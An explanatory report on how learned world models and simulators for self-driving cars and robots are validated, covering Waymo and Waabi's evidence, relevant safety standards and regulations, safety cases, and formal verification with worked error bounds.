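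In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (Waymo, 2026). It generates camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can use it to replay a recorded drive with different actions, or to create scenes such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo says this prepares its cars for situations they have never encountered. The announcement gives no measurement of how closely the simulated drives match real ones, so readers can't judge from it how far to trust the results.

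Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the driving system, the simulator and the "critic" that evaluates the driving all come from one foundation model. Improvements in one can therefore benefit the others, but there is a risk of common-mode failure, in which the same flaw affects all three. A separate layer in the car checks each planned path, but it may not be fully independent because the same foundation model produces some of the signals for checking paths.

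Waymo says in the same post that no amount of simulation can reproduce the range of situations its cars meet when driving themselves. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists twelve criteria for releasing a new version, on the grounds that no single measure can establish safety. Waymo also compares its predictions before a release with what then happens on the road. This comparison tests the whole process, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk. Waymo acknowledges in the post that the industry has no agreed way to decide when a vehicle is ready.

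Waymo's strongest evidence is its driving record. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's figures, its cars have driven 127 million miles without a human driver and had about a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had. This is good evidence about the safety of the complete service in the places where it operated. It doesn't show how much the simulator contributed, or that a car tested mainly in simulation would be as safe in a new city.

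Waabi, a Canadian company, says it runs the same driving scenarios on a test track or road and in its simulator, then measures how similarly the vehicle behaves. Axios reports a "realism score" of 99.7 per cent. Waabi argues that comparing overall statistics isn't enough, because a simulator can match the average amount of hard braking without showing whether a vehicle brakes in the right places. Paired drives avoid that problem, but the realism score is not a failure rate, because the remaining 0.3 per cent could be a harmless difference in speed or a missed pedestrian.

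Two specialists quoted by Axios are more sceptical. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University says that even the best simulators cannot predict every hazard. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, objects to using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them, and predicts that this will lead to deaths.

### What standards and laws ask for

Existing rules already apply to many machines that could contain a world model:

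| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Vehicle developers must look for situations in which a system can cause harm even though nothing is broken |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Developers of AI for road vehicles must set safety requirements, manage the training data and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| UL 4600 | First published in 2020, third edition in 2023 | Developers of self-driving vehicles must write a safety case, without a fixed number of test miles |
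| ISO 10218 | Revised in 2025 | Makers and installers of industrial robots must assess risks and provide reliable protection, such as stops and speed limits |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour" |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties starting in stages | Providers of high-risk AI must manage risks and data, allow human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness |

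The ISO and UL documents are voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer requires them, while the EU regulations are binding. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment, and duties for such products start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2028. Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars because cars have their own approval laws.

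A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) says it should explain the system, how the company developed it, how it was validated and the test results. The usual aim is "absence of unreasonable risk", which *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) traces to ISO 21448 and an earlier standard for vehicle electronics. This wording leaves developers and regulators to decide how much risk is reasonable.

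ISO 21448 is especially relevant to world models because a wrong prediction can cause a crash even when every component works as designed. Developers who follow the standard distinguish known dangerous situations from unknown ones and work to reduce both. A learned simulator can help with the known situations by generating many variations of them, but it may never produce the unknown ones.

An industrial robot's protective stop often has to average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating that by testing one machine would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of switches and circuits, and add a second channel in case one fails. Neural networks have no comparable table of failure rates, so the simplest approach is to keep the network out of the protective stop.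 Conventional equipment then limits what the robot can do when the learned policy makes a mistake.

This works less well for a humanoid, which may fall on someone if its power is cut. It also fails when the danger doesn't depend on speed or distance, as when a robot gives a patient the wrong medicine.

None of the documents in the table sets a required accuracy for a learned world model. The EU's 2022 approval rules for automated vehicles require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible, but Oefinger and colleagues say that existing procedures of this kind assume a physics-based simulator. Until better methods exist, Zhang, Wald and colleagues recommend keeping rigorous field tests, with monitoring and incident reports once a system is in use.

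### Proofs about a world model

Testing can cover only a sample of situations. *Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a written requirement in every case allowed by a model of the system. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes world models designed for formal verification. For example, a warehouse robot might be required to deliver its package eventually and never collide with anyone. As the robot learned, a verifier would check this requirement against the robot's world model and issue a certificate that also stated how accurate the model was.

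Engineers could reuse such a model when the task changed, verifying the new requirement against it instead of starting another series of tests. The verifier could also reject an unsafe policy before the robot tried it. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda and acknowledges that current methods need an accurate model of the hazards, need to know the full dynamics, or do not work in large environments.

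The main objection is that a proof about a model applies to the world only as far as the model fits it. In Delgrange's example, the robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data contain no forklifts there. The proof is correct, but a forklift can still hit the robot. Delgrange responds that the verifier should mark such routes as uncertified, which requires it to detect where the data are too sparse.

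The size of the gap depends on δ, the worst-case one-step error from the simulation lemma. Over k steps:

real chance of a collision ≤ chance proved for the model + k × δ

Even if a verifier proves that no collision can happen in the model, the real chance of a collision could be 1 per cent when δ is 1 in 10,000 and the trip takes 100 steps. Reducing that chance to 1 in 10,000 requires a δ of 1 in a million. By the rule for clean trials, confirming this δ for one action in one situation would take about 3 million trials. The proof establishes what follows from the model, but engineers still need statistical evidence that the model is right.

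*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) limits the proof to a separate safety module. A verifier divides the module's possible inputs into certified and uncertified ones, and a protective controller takes over when an input is uncertified. With high probability, only a small fraction of the certified inputs are unsafe. However, the robot may meet the unsafe inputs more often than the others, so its safety also depends on how often it meets each input. If 0.1 per cent of the certified inputs are unsafe but the robot meets each of them 50 times as often as each of the others, about 5 per cent of its encounters with certified inputs are unsafe.

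Many current world models would be hard to verify. To prove that a forklift never comes within a metre of a person, a verifier needs their positions, and a model that outputs only video doesn't provide them. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 papers that built world models and found only six that included a way to look up objects' states or physical properties while the model was running.

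A more practical approach is to verify against a deliberately cautious model, which must cover every possible event but doesn't have to predict which will occur. For the warehouse robot, engineers could assume that an obstacle is always standing just out of sight. If the robot can see 1 metre ahead, the braking formula allows a speed of up to 1.3 metres a second. If a forklift could be coming towards it at 2 metres a second, the robot would have to slow to about 0.2 metres a second to stop before they met. The cautious model makes the robot slower, but its assumptions about visibility, braking and forklift speed are few enough to check in the warehouse.
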